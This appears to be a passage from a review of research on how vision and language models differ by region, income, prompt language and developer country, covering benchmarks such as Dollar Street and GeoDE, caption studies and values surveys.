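Poor homes in Dollar Street are concentrated in some regions, so an accuracy gap between countries could be due to income, and a gap between income levels could be due to geography. DeVries and colleagues repeated their analysis with 2,221 pictures from India alone, and accuracy still rose with income. To isolate the effect of geography, researchers would need to compare families with similar incomes in different countries.

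GeoDE, a newer collection, comes closer to this. In *GeoDE* (2023), Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues paid more than 4,500 people in six regions to photograph 40 kinds of object, and received 61,940 pictures at $1.08 each. Each object had to be well lit and unobstructed, and to fill at least a quarter of the frame. Dollar Street's photographers had deliberately visited poor and isolated places, so *Improving Geo-diversity of Generated Images with Contextualized Vendi Score Guidance* (2024) suggests that incomes vary less in GeoDE.

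Ramaswamy and colleagues tested CLIP, a model that the American company OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. It recognised 85.8 per cent of objects in pictures from Europe and 78.7 per cent in pictures from Africa. The differences were much larger for some objects. CLIP recognised 95 per cent of stoves from the Americas but only 67 per cent of those from East Asia. For 31 of the 40 kinds of object, accuracy in at least one region differed from the overall figure by more than chance would explain.

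The word "stove" had also confused the people contributing pictures, who sent in too few until the organisers explained that any electric, gas or induction cooking surface would count.

The researchers then trained one classifier on ImageNet pictures and another on the same number of pictures, mostly from GeoDE. Accuracy on new GeoDE pictures rose from 62.7 to 86.7 per cent for Africa and from 69.9 to 90.0 per cent for Europe. Much of this gain must have come from learning GeoDE's photographic style, since Europe gained almost as much as Africa. But accuracy on Dollar Street also rose, from 60 to 69 per cent. When the researchers added GeoDE pictures from only one region, accuracy rose more for that region than for Europe, so local photographs helped especially with local objects.

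### Training only on English captions

Pouget, Beyer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested the influence of training data more directly in *No Filter*. Developers of models like CLIP often discard every picture without an English caption. The researchers trained otherwise identical models with and without this filter.

Their models, of a type called SigLIP, contain one network that turns a picture into a list of numbers and another that does the same for text. Training compares each picture with its own caption and with the captions of other pictures. For each pairing, the penalty is

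log(1 + e<sup>*z*(*b* − *ts*)</sup>)

where *s* is the similarity of the two lists, *z* is 1 for the right caption and −1 for a wrong one, and *t* and *b* are numbers the model also learns, with *t* above zero. The penalty falls as a picture becomes more similar to its own caption and less similar to the others. To name an object, the model compares the picture with every possible label and gives the most similar one.

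The researchers trained one set of models on pictures with English captions only, a second on pictures with captions in all languages, and a third on the same pictures as the second, with all the captions machine-translated into English. The third set matters because the tests used English labels, and a multilingual model might fail because its English is weaker rather than because the objects are unfamiliar. Every model learned from 10 billion examples, and the researchers trained three of each kind to see how much results varied by chance.

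| Test | English only (%) | Worldwide (%) | Worldwide, translated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| GeoDE | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |

The English-only models did best on ImageNet and worst on the other three tests. One mistook the Milad Tower in Iran for Canada's CN Tower. A developer who checked only ImageNet would conclude that the filter had improved the model.

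On Dollar Street, training on translated worldwide data rather than English-only data improved accuracy on pictures from Africa and South America but reduced it on pictures from North America and Europe. The developer's country can't explain this, because the same team built all the models. English-only data also produced a wider accuracy gap between the richest and poorest homes: 32.5 points, compared with 27.4 for the translated data.

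However, caption language is only a rough guide to where a picture comes from, and the worldwide data did not help with every language. In a test of concepts chosen by native speakers of five languages, translated worldwide data improved accuracy on concepts from Indonesian, Turkish and Mandarin speakers but made little difference for Tamil and Swahili.

### Whether the order of training matters

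Pouget and colleagues also switched some models from one kind of data to the other partway through training. This resembles testing whether early contact with unfamiliar faces matters more than late contact. The table compares models switched after five-sixths of their training with models that never switched. "Worldwide" here means the translated version.

| Training data | Landmarks (%) | ImageNet (%) |
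|---|---|---|
| English throughout | 43.8 | 70.4 |
| Worldwide throughout | 49.5 | 68.2 |
| Worldwide, then English | 45.9 | 70.3 |
| English, then worldwide | 46.2 | 68.5 |

Training on worldwide data first and English data last gave almost the same ImageNet score as training on English data throughout, and a score 2 points higher on landmarks. The opposite order gave a similar improvement on landmarks but lost nearly 2 points on ImageNet. Pouget and colleagues therefore recommend training on worldwide data first, then briefly on English data.

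This is only weak evidence for a critical period. When worldwide data made up the last third of training instead of the last sixth, the landmark score reached 49.2 per cent, almost as high as with worldwide data throughout. So the models could still learn about foreign landmarks late in training. They could also lose that knowledge quickly, since using English data for the last sixth of training removed nearly two-thirds of the advantage on landmarks.

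Mixing English and worldwide data from the start worked at least as well as the recommended order. A model trained on five parts English data to one part worldwide data scored 46.4 per cent on landmarks and 70.3 per cent on ImageNet. But a developer who already has a model trained on worldwide data can train it further on English data using less than a twelfth of the compute needed to start again.

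### More recent models

Newer models recognise nearly all the objects in GeoDE but still do much worse on photographs from poor homes in Dollar Street. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's successor to SigLIP, a model that developers can use as the visual part of an image-and-language model. Ninety per cent of its training examples came from English web pages and the rest from pages in other languages. The largest version scored 95.7 per cent on GeoDE and 57.2 per cent on Dollar Street, where its accuracy differed by 28 points between income levels. The overall Dollar Street score may be low partly because the test matches household items only loosely to ImageNet's categories.

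More data alone has not closed the income gap. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) increased the number of different training examples from 10 billion to 100 billion without lengthening training. Their largest model's errors in identifying the country of a Dollar Street picture fell from 59.1 to 53.7 per cent. But its gap between income levels in naming objects narrowed only from 33.0 to 32.1 points, and a medium-sized model's gap grew slightly. The largest model's gap between regions on GeoDE was only 2.7 points. This suggests that income now matters more than region, although GeoDE's rules about lighting and framing also make its pictures easier.

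Wang and colleagues also found that filters meant to remove poor-quality examples made models worse on culturally diverse tests. One filter used CLIP to keep only pictures whose captions matched them well enough.

Meta's DINOv3 learns from pictures without captions, so an English-caption filter can't be the direct cause of its gaps. *DINOv3* (2025) compares it with two earlier models on household pictures:

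| Model | Low income (%) | High income (%) | Africa (%) | Europe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEERv2 | 59.7 | 86.6 | 65.9 | 85.6 |
| DINOv2 | 67.4 | 90.5 | 74.0 | 89.7 |
| DINOv3 | 69.6 | 90.9 | 76.7 | 90.7 |

The income gap fell from 27 points to 21 across these models, and the gap between Africa and Europe fell from 20 to 14. By contrast, *STAMP* (2026), which presents a way to predict how well models will handle unfamiliar pictures, found that the models it ranks highest were more accurate for every income group on Dollar Street, but that the improvement was larger for richer homes. The two results may differ because DINOv2 already scored above 90 per cent on high-income homes, which left DINOv3 little room to improve there.

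These tests have one right label per picture, so they can't show what a model would mention when several descriptions are correct. They also don't test the pictures that models produce. *GeoDiv* (2026) examines four image generators' pictures of things such as houses and cars in 16 countries, and uses other AI models to rate how wealthy and well maintained the scenes look. The rating models consistently scored scenes from India, Nigeria and Colombia as poor and badly maintained, and newer generators produced less varied pictures. Some of the low ratings could come from the rating models themselves, which may have learned to associate unfamiliar houses with poverty.

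## What image-and-language models notice and describe

Researchers have to compare whole descriptions rather than single labels to find out what a model mentions by default. Many start from an experiment with human viewers.

### Fish, ponds and attention

Masuda and Nisbett (2001), in *Attending holistically versus analytically*, showed Japanese and American students short animations of underwater scenes and asked what they had seen. Americans usually began by describing a large fish in the foreground, whereas Japanese students began with the setting, such as a lake or pond. Nisbett says in the University of Michigan's *East, West cultures may see things differently, says ISR researcher* that the Japanese students made about 70 per cent more statements about the background. CUNY's textbook chapter *Culture and Vision* gives the figure as 60 per cent and reports that Japanese students were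 twice as likely to describe relationships, such as a frog climbing on weeds.

Psychologists distinguish analytic attention, which focuses on the central object, from holistic attention, which focuses on the setting and how things relate to each other. A 2005 eye-tracking study by Chua, Boland and Nisbett supported the distinction. According to *The Cross‐Cultural Interplay of Visual Attention and Artistic Design in Comics*, North Americans in the study looked at the main object sooner and for longer, while Asian participants looked more at the background.

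Other visual tests have given less consistent results. Hakim, Simons and colleagues (2017), in *Do Easterners and Westerners Differ in Visual Cognition?*, repeated three well-known tests with a much larger sample than the original studies. The tests measured whether people favour overall shapes or details, how they judge lengths, and how well they spot changes in a picture. American students and Asian students living in the United States showed few reliable differences. However, the Asian students may have adapted to American surroundings, and the underwater experiment was not among the three tests. The University of the Philippines describes a study in several countries where the results also did not divide into West and East, and Filipino participants performed much like Slovak ones.

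Even where two groups do differ, the reason may be their language or surroundings rather than culture in general. Tajima and Duffield (2010), in *Japanese Versus Chinese Differences in Picture Description and Recall*, suspected that Japanese grammar leads speakers to mention the background, and found that Japanese and Chinese speakers described pictures differently. Ueda and Komiya (2012), in *Cultural Adaptation of Visual Attention*, found that after people looked at scenes from Japan, their eyes moved over a wider area of unrelated pictures, but scenes from the United States had no such effect.

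A model could learn habits of description from text in a particular language or from captions written by people in a particular place, even though it has no eye movements.

### Captions in seven languages

In *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages*, Ye, Santy and colleagues (2023) used a collection of 3,600 photographs from around the world, captioned by speakers of many languages who all had the same instructions. The researchers translated captions in seven of these languages into English with GPT-4 so that they could analyse them all with the same software. Native speakers judged that the translations kept 98 per cent of the important visual information.

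Software then turned each caption into a scene graph, a list of the objects, their attributes and the relations between them. For example, "a brown dog asleep on a red sofa" contains two objects (dog and sofa), two attributes (brown and red) and one relation (asleep on). Ye and colleagues combined the graphs for captions of the same picture, counting repeated items once. If a second caption included a window behind the sofa, the combined graph would gain one object and one relation. The researchers compared sets of captions in one language with sets in three languages, and did the same for captions from Google's commercial captioning service.

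| Language of the captions | Objects (people) | Relations (people) | Attributes (people) | Objects (Google) | Relations (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.59 | 1.54 | 1.27 | 3.65 | 2.96 |
| French | 2.92 | 1.76 | 1.66 | 3.51 | 2.83 |
| German | 3.16 | 1.94 | 1.97 | 3.60 | 2.89 |
| Russian | 3.03 | 1.88 | 1.74 | 3.86 | 3.20 |
| Chinese | 2.99 | 1.71 | 2.01 | 3.46 | 2.68 |
| Japanese | 3.41 | 1.99 | 2.47 | 3.13 | 2.37 |
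| Korean | 2.71 | 1.59 | 1.46 | 3.18 | 2.47 |
| Three languages mixed (average) | 4.35 | 2.94 | 2.97 | 4.17 | 3.40 |

Sets of human captions that mixed languages contained 46 per cent more objects, and about two-thirds more relations and attributes, than the average single-language set. Speakers of different languages therefore mentioned partly different things. Many of the objects missing from the English captions were in the background.

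The Japanese captions fit Masuda and Nisbett's finding, since they mention the most objects and relations. But the Chinese and Korean captions mention fewer relations than the German and Russian ones, so the table doesn't show a general contrast between East Asia and the West.

Google's service also covered more when the researchers mixed languages, but it didn't rank the languages as the human captions did. Its Japanese captions mentioned the fewest objects and relations, while Japanese people's captions mentioned the most. A model's descriptions can evidently differ by language without matching the differences between speakers of those languages.

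Ye and colleagues also tested LLaVA, which joins an image network to a language model. The image network processes a picture the same way whatever the user's language, so any difference between languages must arise in the language model. Captions in three languages again covered about 24 per cent more objects than captions in one. But LLaVA named an average of 4.54 objects in both Chinese and English.

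These differences are hard to see in any single caption. When the researchers trained a classifier to identify a translated caption's original language, it was right 16.4 per cent of the time, compared with 14.3 per cent for random guessing. They took this as evidence that translation had left few traces of the original languages. It also suggests that a caption's content is a weak clue to its writer's language, and that the differences appear only across many pictures.

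### Training on captions from one language or several

To see whether a model would learn these habits, Ye and colleagues took a captioning model called GIT and trained separate copies on the same 1,800 photographs. Each copy learned from captions that had originally been in a different language, and one learned from an equal mix of all seven. Because the captions were translations, every copy wrote in English. The researchers then compared its captions for new photographs with captions from each language. They used SPICE, a score that measures overlap in content rather than wording. These are some of the results with captions from Google's service:

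| Trained on captions from | Score on English | Score on Chinese | Score on Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.271 | 0.218 | 0.229 |
| Chinese | 0.199 | 0.247 | 0.220 |
| Japanese | 0.212 | 0.226 | 0.266 |
| All seven languages | 0.239 | 0.235 | 0.243 |

Developer origin can't explain this crossover, because one team trained every copy from the same starting model. The copies learned what their captions tended to mention. Google's service may have its own tendencies in each language, but the same pattern appeared with human-written captions.

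The copy trained on all seven languages did not come first in any language, but it did fairly well in all of them. With the human captions, it came second in five of the seven, behind the copy trained on that language alone. A developer who wants one model for users in many countries could reasonably accept that loss in performance.

### The language of the prompt and the language of pretraining

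Most developers build an image-and-language model from an existing language model. They connect it to an image network and train the two together on pictures with text, a stage called fusion. In *See It from My Perspective*, Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) tested whether the text the language model was first trained on affects how the finished system interprets pictures.

The researchers used three tasks. In the first, models named household objects from Dollar Street. In the second, they answered multiple-choice questions about photographs, such as which food a picture shows. The third task used paintings that both English and Chinese speakers had labelled with an emotion, such as awe or sadness. A painting has no correct emotion, so the researchers measured how well a model's answers matched each group's labels.

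For each task, they divided the model's score on Western material by its score on East Asian material, so a ratio above 1 means that the model did better on Western material. They first tested six existing models, including two versions of Qwen-VL from the Chinese company Alibaba. Over 90 per cent of the results favoured the West. The Qwen models supplied a third of the results, so most of their results must have favoured the West too. Switching the prompt from English to Chinese lowered the ratio in only 15 of 30 comparisons.

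The researchers then built their own models by joining the same image network to either Llama 2 or Baichuan 2. Both language models had the same number of parameters and had learned from 2 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), but Llama 2's text was mostly English and Baichuan 2's was a balanced mix of English and Chinese. These are the ratios for emotions in paintings:

| Language model | Prompt in English | Prompt in Chinese |
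|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2.20 | 1.82 |
| Baichuan 2 | 1.98 | 1.16 |

Changing only the prompt cut the ratio by 17 per cent, and changing only the language model cut it by 10 per cent. Making both changes brought it down to 1.16, well below the 1.64 or so expected if the two effects multiplied. A Chinese prompt therefore lowered the ratio far more when the model had been trained on a lot of Chinese text.

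The contrast was sharper for paintings that one group found positive and the other negative, where the ratio fell from 3.45 for Llama 2 with English prompts to 1.23 for Baichuan 2 with Chinese prompts. Ananthram and colleagues also converted the models' internal activity on these paintings into the nearest words. In Llama 2 the words were English even when the model was writing Chinese, while in Baichuan 2 they were in both languages. This may be why Llama 2 could write fluent Chinese without matching Chinese speakers' reactions.

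Pretraining also affected accuracy on the questions about photographs, which do have right answers. With Chinese prompts, the Llama 2 model was 1.50 times as accurate on the Western questions as on the Chinese ones, and the Baichuan 2 model was 1.17 times as accurate. The two sets of questions came from different collections, so some of the Western advantage could be due to easier questions. The difference between the two models is better evidence of pretraining's effect, because both answered the same questions.

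Using captions in both languages during fusion was no substitute for pretraining on Chinese text. The captions made no consistent difference on the tasks with right answers. On the paintings, they raised Baichuan 2's ratio with English prompts from 1.98 to 3.40 and left its ratio with Chinese prompts unchanged. The model had become better at giving English speakers' reactions in English, which could be a worse bias or a useful adaptation depending on who is using it.

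Ananthram and colleagues attribute the difference between Llama 2 and Baichuan 2 to the mix of languages in pretraining. That is plausible, but post-training could also have contributed, because the researchers used the chat version of each model, and Llama 2 comes from Meta while Baichuan 2 comes from a Chinese company. To rule this out, one team would have to pretrain two language models that differ only in their text.

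### Psychological tests in Chinese and English

The distinction between holistic and analytic thinking also covers reasoning. In Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, the researchers gave psychological tests to OpenAI's GPT-4 and Baidu's ERNIE 3.5, mostly as text. According to Dolan (2026), in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*, they ran each test 100 times in English and 100 times in Chinese, starting afresh each time. Three of the tests measured cognitive style:

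- **Explaining behaviour.** The model read short stories and rated how far a person's character or situation had caused their actions. Giving more weight to the situation counts as holistic.
- **Judging arguments.** One argument ran that all things made of plants are healthy, cigarettes are made of plants, and therefore cigarettes are healthy. The conclusion follows from the premises, so accepting the argument as valid counts as analytic. Rejecting it because the conclusion is absurd counts as holistic.
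- **Predicting change.** The model estimated, for instance, how likely two fighting kindergarten children were to become lovers as adults. Expecting more change counts as holistic.

On all three, the answers were more holistic in Chinese and more analytic in English. Other tests measured social orientation, or how much someone puts the group before the individual. In one, the model chose a pair of circles to represent how close a person is to family or colleagues, and the circles it chose overlapped more when it was prompted in Chinese.

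The language also affected practical advice. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* describes a test in which GPT had to choose between two insurance slogans. GPT leaned towards the one about "your family's future" when asked in Chinese and the one about "your future" when asked in English.

All these differences arose within a single model, so they can't be due to where its developer is based. GPT and ERNIE also shifted in the same direction, probably because both had learned from Chinese and English text that reflects different habits of thought, though the researchers could not inspect the training data. When the researchers wrote in English but told the model that it was an average person born and living in China, its answers became much more like those it gave in Chinese. It could evidently produce either style in English, and the language of the prompt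 affected which one it used by default.

The results may not apply to other questions or models. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, point out that the original tests had only about 4 to 12 items each. Asking the same four questions 100 times gives a precise estimate for those questions but little evidence about other questions on the same theme. They wrote 30 to 60 new items for each of four experiments and tried them on eight newer models, four American and four Chinese. They found no overall effect of prompt language in any experiment and no difference between the Chinese and American models. A few models shifted on particular tests, including GPT on two.

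Sun and Wang could not replicate the study exactly because Lu and colleagues had not released their test items. They also asked the models to give reasons for their answers, which might make the models less likely to answer out of habit. In the experiment on explaining behaviour, they told the models, in both languages, to answer as an average Chinese person. Lu and colleagues had found that this kind of instruction makes English answers resemble Chinese ones, so it could have hidden an effect of language. Even so, the effect disappeared with new questions and newer models, which makes it a weak basis for claims about how AI "thinks" in Chinese.

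### An American and a Chinese system on the same pictures

*Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) varied both the prompt language and the developer's country, and included tasks with pictures. It compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, using each company's image generator for drawing tasks. Each system did every task 100 times in each language. In one task, modelled on Masuda and Nisbett's experiment, the systems described a complex scene, and other AI models counted the objects mentioned in each description.

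| Task | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, Chinese | ERNIE 4.5, English | ERNIE 4.5, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects mentioned in a scene | 8.75 | 8.57 | 13.06 | 11.56 |
| Preference for grouping by relationship | 7.30 | 8.90 | 6.78 | 5.30 |

ERNIE mentioned more objects than GPT-4o in both languages, as we would expect of a Chinese system from the human research. But it mentioned more in English than in Chinese, the opposite of what we would expect if Chinese prompts led to holistic descriptions. The count also included every object, not just those in the background, so ERNIE may simply have written longer descriptions.

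In the grouping task, the systems chose which two of three things, such as a seagull, the sky and a dog, belong together. Pairing the seagull with the sky groups them by relationship, which is more common among East Asians, while pairing it with the dog groups them by category. GPT-4o grouped by relationship more often than ERNIE did. Hu and colleagues found no overall effect of language on this task, but the table shows that Chinese prompts made GPT-4o group by relationship more often and ERNIE less often, and these two effects cancel out.

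The drawing tasks also gave mixed results. When asked for a landscape, OpenAI's generator included more objects than Baidu's (11.5 against 8.1) and drew a higher horizon, both of which are more typical of East Asian drawings. When asked to show a person succeeding at an important goal, the generators matched the human pattern. OpenAI's produced 113 pictures of excited or similarly energetic happiness and 2 of calm happiness, while Baidu's produced 79 and 41.

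Hu and colleagues also tested how the systems judged smiles. Americans are more likely than East Asians to prefer a big smile to a small one. When the systems were asked which of two faces they would rather be, ERNIE chose the bigger smile 78 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 60 per cent, the reverse of the human difference. But when asked which face was calmer, GPT-4o chose the bigger smile 46 per cent of the time, close to chance, while ERNIE chose it only 1 per cent of the time. So at least some of the differences may reflect how well each system could compare the faces rather than its preferences.

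Hu and colleagues conclude that AI systems have a "machine culture" of their own, which neither their developers nor the prompt language determines. The results are evidence against a simple rule that Chinese systems see images the way Chinese people do. However, the study included only one company per country, so it can't show that origin has no influence.

### Whether the tests reward stereotypes

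Many of these tests score a model as culturally Chinese if its answers are holistic and as American if they are analytic. A model could score well by applying a stereotype to everyone who writes in Chinese. Even a real difference between two groups predicts little about individuals. If the groups' averages differ by half a standard deviation, which psychologists consider a medium-sized effect, a random member of the higher-scoring group will outscore a random member of the other only about 64 per cent of the time.

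The objection is strongest where researchers judge a model against a general claim about East and West. Hu and colleagues mark each result by whether it agrees with earlier findings about people, but some of the research on visual attention has replicated poorly. If people may not reliably show a difference, a model's failure to reproduce it isn't evidence that the model lacks a cultural vantage point.

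This criticism applies less to tests that use people's own responses to the same material. Ye and colleagues counted what caption writers mentioned without deciding in advance what a Japanese caption should contain, and their results did not divide between East and West as expected. Ananthram and colleagues used real reactions to paintings, but kept only paintings for which at least three of the five people in a language group had chosen the same emotion. This excludes many cases where speakers of the same language disagreed, so each group looks more uniform than it is. Ananthram and colleagues acknowledge that treating language or country as a fixed culture risks reinforcing stereotypes.

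Researchers could reduce the problem by checking whether a model's answers vary as much as people's do, as well as whether the averages match. When Hu and colleagues asked ERNIE in English how often it would ideally feel various kinds of calm happiness, it gave the highest possible rating in all 100 runs. No group of 100 people would agree so completely, but a comparison of averages wouldn't show this, and could make the rating look like a Chinese trait because Chinese people tend to value calm more than Americans do. ERNIE also rated excitement higher than GPT-4o did. Hu and colleagues think post-training had taught it to be as positive as possible about everything, although they didn't test a version from before post-training.

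## Chinese-made and American-made language models on surveys of values

Sociologists and psychologists have asked thousands of people in China and the United States about their moral attitudes. Researchers can put the same questions to language models from both countries and compare the answers. If models inherited the values of their developers' country, they would answer more like people from that country.

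### How a model takes a survey

Many of these studies take their questions from the World Values Survey, which has covered more than 90 countries since 1981. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) gives the usual reason for preferring surveys to sources such as everyday conversation, which is that surveys use the same questions in many countries and record who gave each answer.

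Researchers typically send the model a question and its answer scale, and tell it to reply only with a number. The model's replies are partly random, so researchers ask each question many times and average the answers.

They also need a measure of similarity that ignores how people use the scale. Some people call nearly everything justifiable, and others avoid extreme numbers. To remove these habits, researchers can subtract each respondent's average from their ratings and divide by the standard deviation. If a person's standardised ratings on *n* questions are *z*<sub>1</sub> to *z*<sub>n</sub> and a model's are *w*<sub>1</sub> to *w*<sub>n</sub>, then

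similarity = (*z*<sub>1</sub>*w*<sub>1</sub> + … + *z*<sub>n</sub>*w*<sub>n</sub>) / *n*

This is called cosine similarity, and for standardised ratings it equals the ordinary correlation. Suppose a model rates the justifiability of divorce as 6, the death penalty as 5 and theft as 4. Its standardised ratings are 1.22, 0 and −1.22. Someone who rates them 8, 5 and 2 has the same standardised ratings, so the similarity is 1, the maximum. Someone who rates them 5, 8 and 2 has standardised ratings of 0, 1.22 and −1.22, so the similarity is 0.5. The measure therefore depends on which actions a model rates as more justifiable than others, not on how low its ratings are overall.

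### Ten Chinese and ten American models

Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, applied this measure to ten models from each country. The Chinese models included versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Ernie, and the American models were versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama.

The researchers used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2.0 and 19 questions from the World Values Survey. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 36 statements about care, equality, proportionality (rewards in line with merit), loyalty, authority and purity, and people rate how well each one describes them. The World Values Survey questions are about whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism can be justified. The researchers already had answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire from 517 Chinese people and 515 Americans, and to the World Values Survey questions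 from 2,808 Chinese people and 2,357 Americans.

The researchers gave each questionnaire in English and in Chinese. In each language, they told the model that it was Chinese, told it that it was American, or said nothing about its nationality. Each model answered 20 times in each of these six conditions.

When the researchers did not mention nationality, every model they could compare was closer to the American respondents than to the Chinese ones. On the World Values Survey questions, a model's similarity to Chinese respondents was on average 0.30 lower than its similarity to Americans. This gap was about 0.285 for the Chinese models and 0.315 for the American ones, a difference of only 0.03. On the moral foundations questionnaire, the gap was about 0.175, with no reliable difference between Chinese and American models.

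On the moral foundations questionnaire, the average Chinese answers were themselves slightly more similar to individual Americans' answers than to those of individual Chinese people. This can happen if Chinese respondents differ more from one another, because any fixed set of answers will then match theirs less well. Some of the models' gap could arise in the same way, but Haslett and colleagues found that the gap was much larger for each of the 20 models than for the Chinese average. On the World Values Survey, the average Chinese answers were closer to those of Chinese individuals.

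The study also can't show that the models' values are specifically American, because it compared them with only two populations. The models might have been even closer to Swedes or Canadians.

### Which questions caused the gap

To find out which questions mattered most, the researchers removed some and measured the gap again. On the moral foundations questionnaire, removing the care statements reduced the gap by about a third, and no other removal brought the models closer to Chinese respondents relative to Americans. Americans and the models, both Chinese-made and American-made, rated care above every other concern, while Chinese respondents gave it only average ratings.

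Four World Values Survey questions contributed most to the gap, and removing any one of them reduced it by 6 to 10 per cent. On these questions, Chinese respondents found homosexuality and casual sex less justifiable than Americans and the models did, and found corporal punishment and illegal claims for government benefits more justifiable. The questions on abortion and divorce contributed a little. On homosexuality, the Chinese models were if anything slightly further from Chinese respondents than the American models were.

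### Chinese prompts, Chinese personas and refusals

Haslett and colleagues conclude that Chinese prompts and personas only slightly reduced the models' lean towards American answers. On the World Values Survey, answers were 0.042 more similar to respondents whose language matched the prompt. Switching the prompt from English to Chinese moves the match from American to Chinese respondents, so it narrows the gap in similarity between the two groups by twice that amount, about 0.08, or roughly a quarter of the gap. Telling a model that it was Chinese rather than American had almost the same effect. On the moral foundations questionnaire, each change reduced the gap by a fifth or less. Though small, these effects were larger than the effect of developer origin on both questionnaires.

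Claude Opus 4, GPT-4, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V2 and Ernie 4.5 refused at least one World Values Survey question in all 20 runs, such as whether abortion is justifiable, so the main comparison on that survey covers 15 models. When the models were assigned a nationality, only GPT-4, DeepSeek-V2 and Yi-34B left questions unanswered, and the same questions stood out. Both American and Chinese models refused questions, so the refusals don't suggest that only Chinese developers train their models to avoid such topics.

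### Two studies that found national differences

In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion, that models reflect the values of the country where they were built. They asked two American and two Chinese models whether they agreed with 281 statements from the debating website Kialo, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned".

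The researchers converted the answers into scores on six cultural dimensions devised by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, including individualism and acceptance of unequal power. They had GPT, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen judge, in English and in Chinese, which dimensions each statement concerned and score agreement with it from −2 to +2 on each of those dimensions. Disagreement received the opposite score. For example, agreeing that unpaid internships should be banned counted as rejecting unequal power.

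The labels came from the same four model families whose values the researchers were measuring. Four people checked a sample of 56 statements. They accepted about 95 per cent of the models' relevance judgments, and their combined scores differed from the models' scores by 0.3 to 0.6 points on average. The checkers came from the United States and Europe, so nobody tested whether a Chinese reader would interpret the statements the same way.

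The main comparison uses only statements on which the American and Chinese models gave different answers. When one group agrees with a statement and the other disagrees, their scores are exact opposites, so this selection makes the groups look far apart even if they rarely differ. The selection doesn't determine which group scores higher, and the direction matched the human difference on all six dimensions. This is some evidence that a model's origin affects its answers, but it gives little indication of how large the effect is.

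The researchers also published average scores for all the relevant statements. These are the scores when GPT and Llama answered in English, and DeepSeek and Qwen in Chinese:

| Dimension | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of unequal power | −0.10 | −0.52 | −0.43 | −0.04 |
| Individualism | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Achievement over quality of life | −0.33 | −0.58 | −0.55 | 0.00 |
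| Avoidance of uncertainty | −0.67 | 0.07 | −0.11 | −0.48 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.18 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Indulgence | −0.34 | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.70 |

The averages for the two American models and the two Chinese models never differ by more than 0.23, but two models from the same country differ by as much as 0.91. On five of the six dimensions, Llama is closest to DeepSeek rather than GPT.

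Negru and colleagues treat DeepSeek as an exception because its answers reject unequal power and score high on indulgence, unlike those of Chinese people in Hofstede's data. They suggest that DeepSeek and Qwen may reflect different sides of Chinese culture, or that DeepSeek's developers had foreign users in mind. But the study included only two Chinese models, so the one treated as an exception makes up half of the Chinese sample.

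An earlier study also seemed to find a national difference. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework*, gave 472 moral scenarios in Chinese to ChatGPT, Gemini, Ernie and ChatGLM, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Each scenario offered two choices, each linked to moral principles, so the researchers could rank the principles a model favoured. Ernie ranked public safety and social order highly, which the researchers consider collectivist, while ChatGPT and Gemini ranked respect for individual wishes highly, which the researchers consider individualist.

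The comparison with people was less clear. Thirty Chinese university students were given the same choices, and ChatGPT and Gemini matched their answers best. ChatGLM came closest to the students only in its ranking of principles. To make the rankings more reliable, the researchers left out choices a model said it was unsure about. ChatGLM was unsure about 43 per cent of its choices, so its ranking is based on the remaining 57 per cent.

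Liu and colleagues suggest that the Chinese models were less decisive because Chinese culture values moderation, but weaker models would probably also be less decisive. When the researchers asked about words for immoral behaviour, ChatGPT called 93 per cent of them immoral and Ernie 69 per cent. When they reversed the question, ChatGPT's judgment stayed consistent for 84 per cent of the words and Ernie's for 53 per cent.

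### One question about God

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) compares whole distributions of answers rather than averages. The researchers asked three small models, Google's Gemma3-12B, the Polish Bielik-11B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, one World Values Survey question about how important God is in the respondent's life, on a scale from 1 to 10.

Each model answered 100 times as each of 63 personas, such as a Chinese man over 65 with little education. The researchers then compared its answers with those of real people of that description. Their measure, the Wasserstein distance, reflects how many answers would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other:

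distance = (1/9) Σ<sub>k=1…9</sub> |*P*(*k*) − *M*(*k*)|

Here *P*(*k*) is the share of people who answered *k* or lower, and *M*(*k*) is the share of the model's answers that are *k* or lower. A distance of 0 means the two sets of answers have the same distribution. If half the people answer 1 and half answer 10, while the model always answers 10, the distance is 0.5, because half the model's answers would have to move the full length of the scale to match the people's.

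| Model | Chinese personas | Slovak personas | American personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik (Poland) | 0.173 | 0.249 | 0.288 |
| Gemma (United States) | 0.199 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| Qwen (China) | 0.436 | 0.286 | 0.348 |

The models' patterns differed across countries, but none did best on its own country. Qwen did worst of all on Chinese personas. About half of Chinese respondents answered 1, while Qwen usually gave fairly high numbers even when the prompt told it to answer as a Chinese person. Gemma was closer than Qwen to both Chinese and American respondents.

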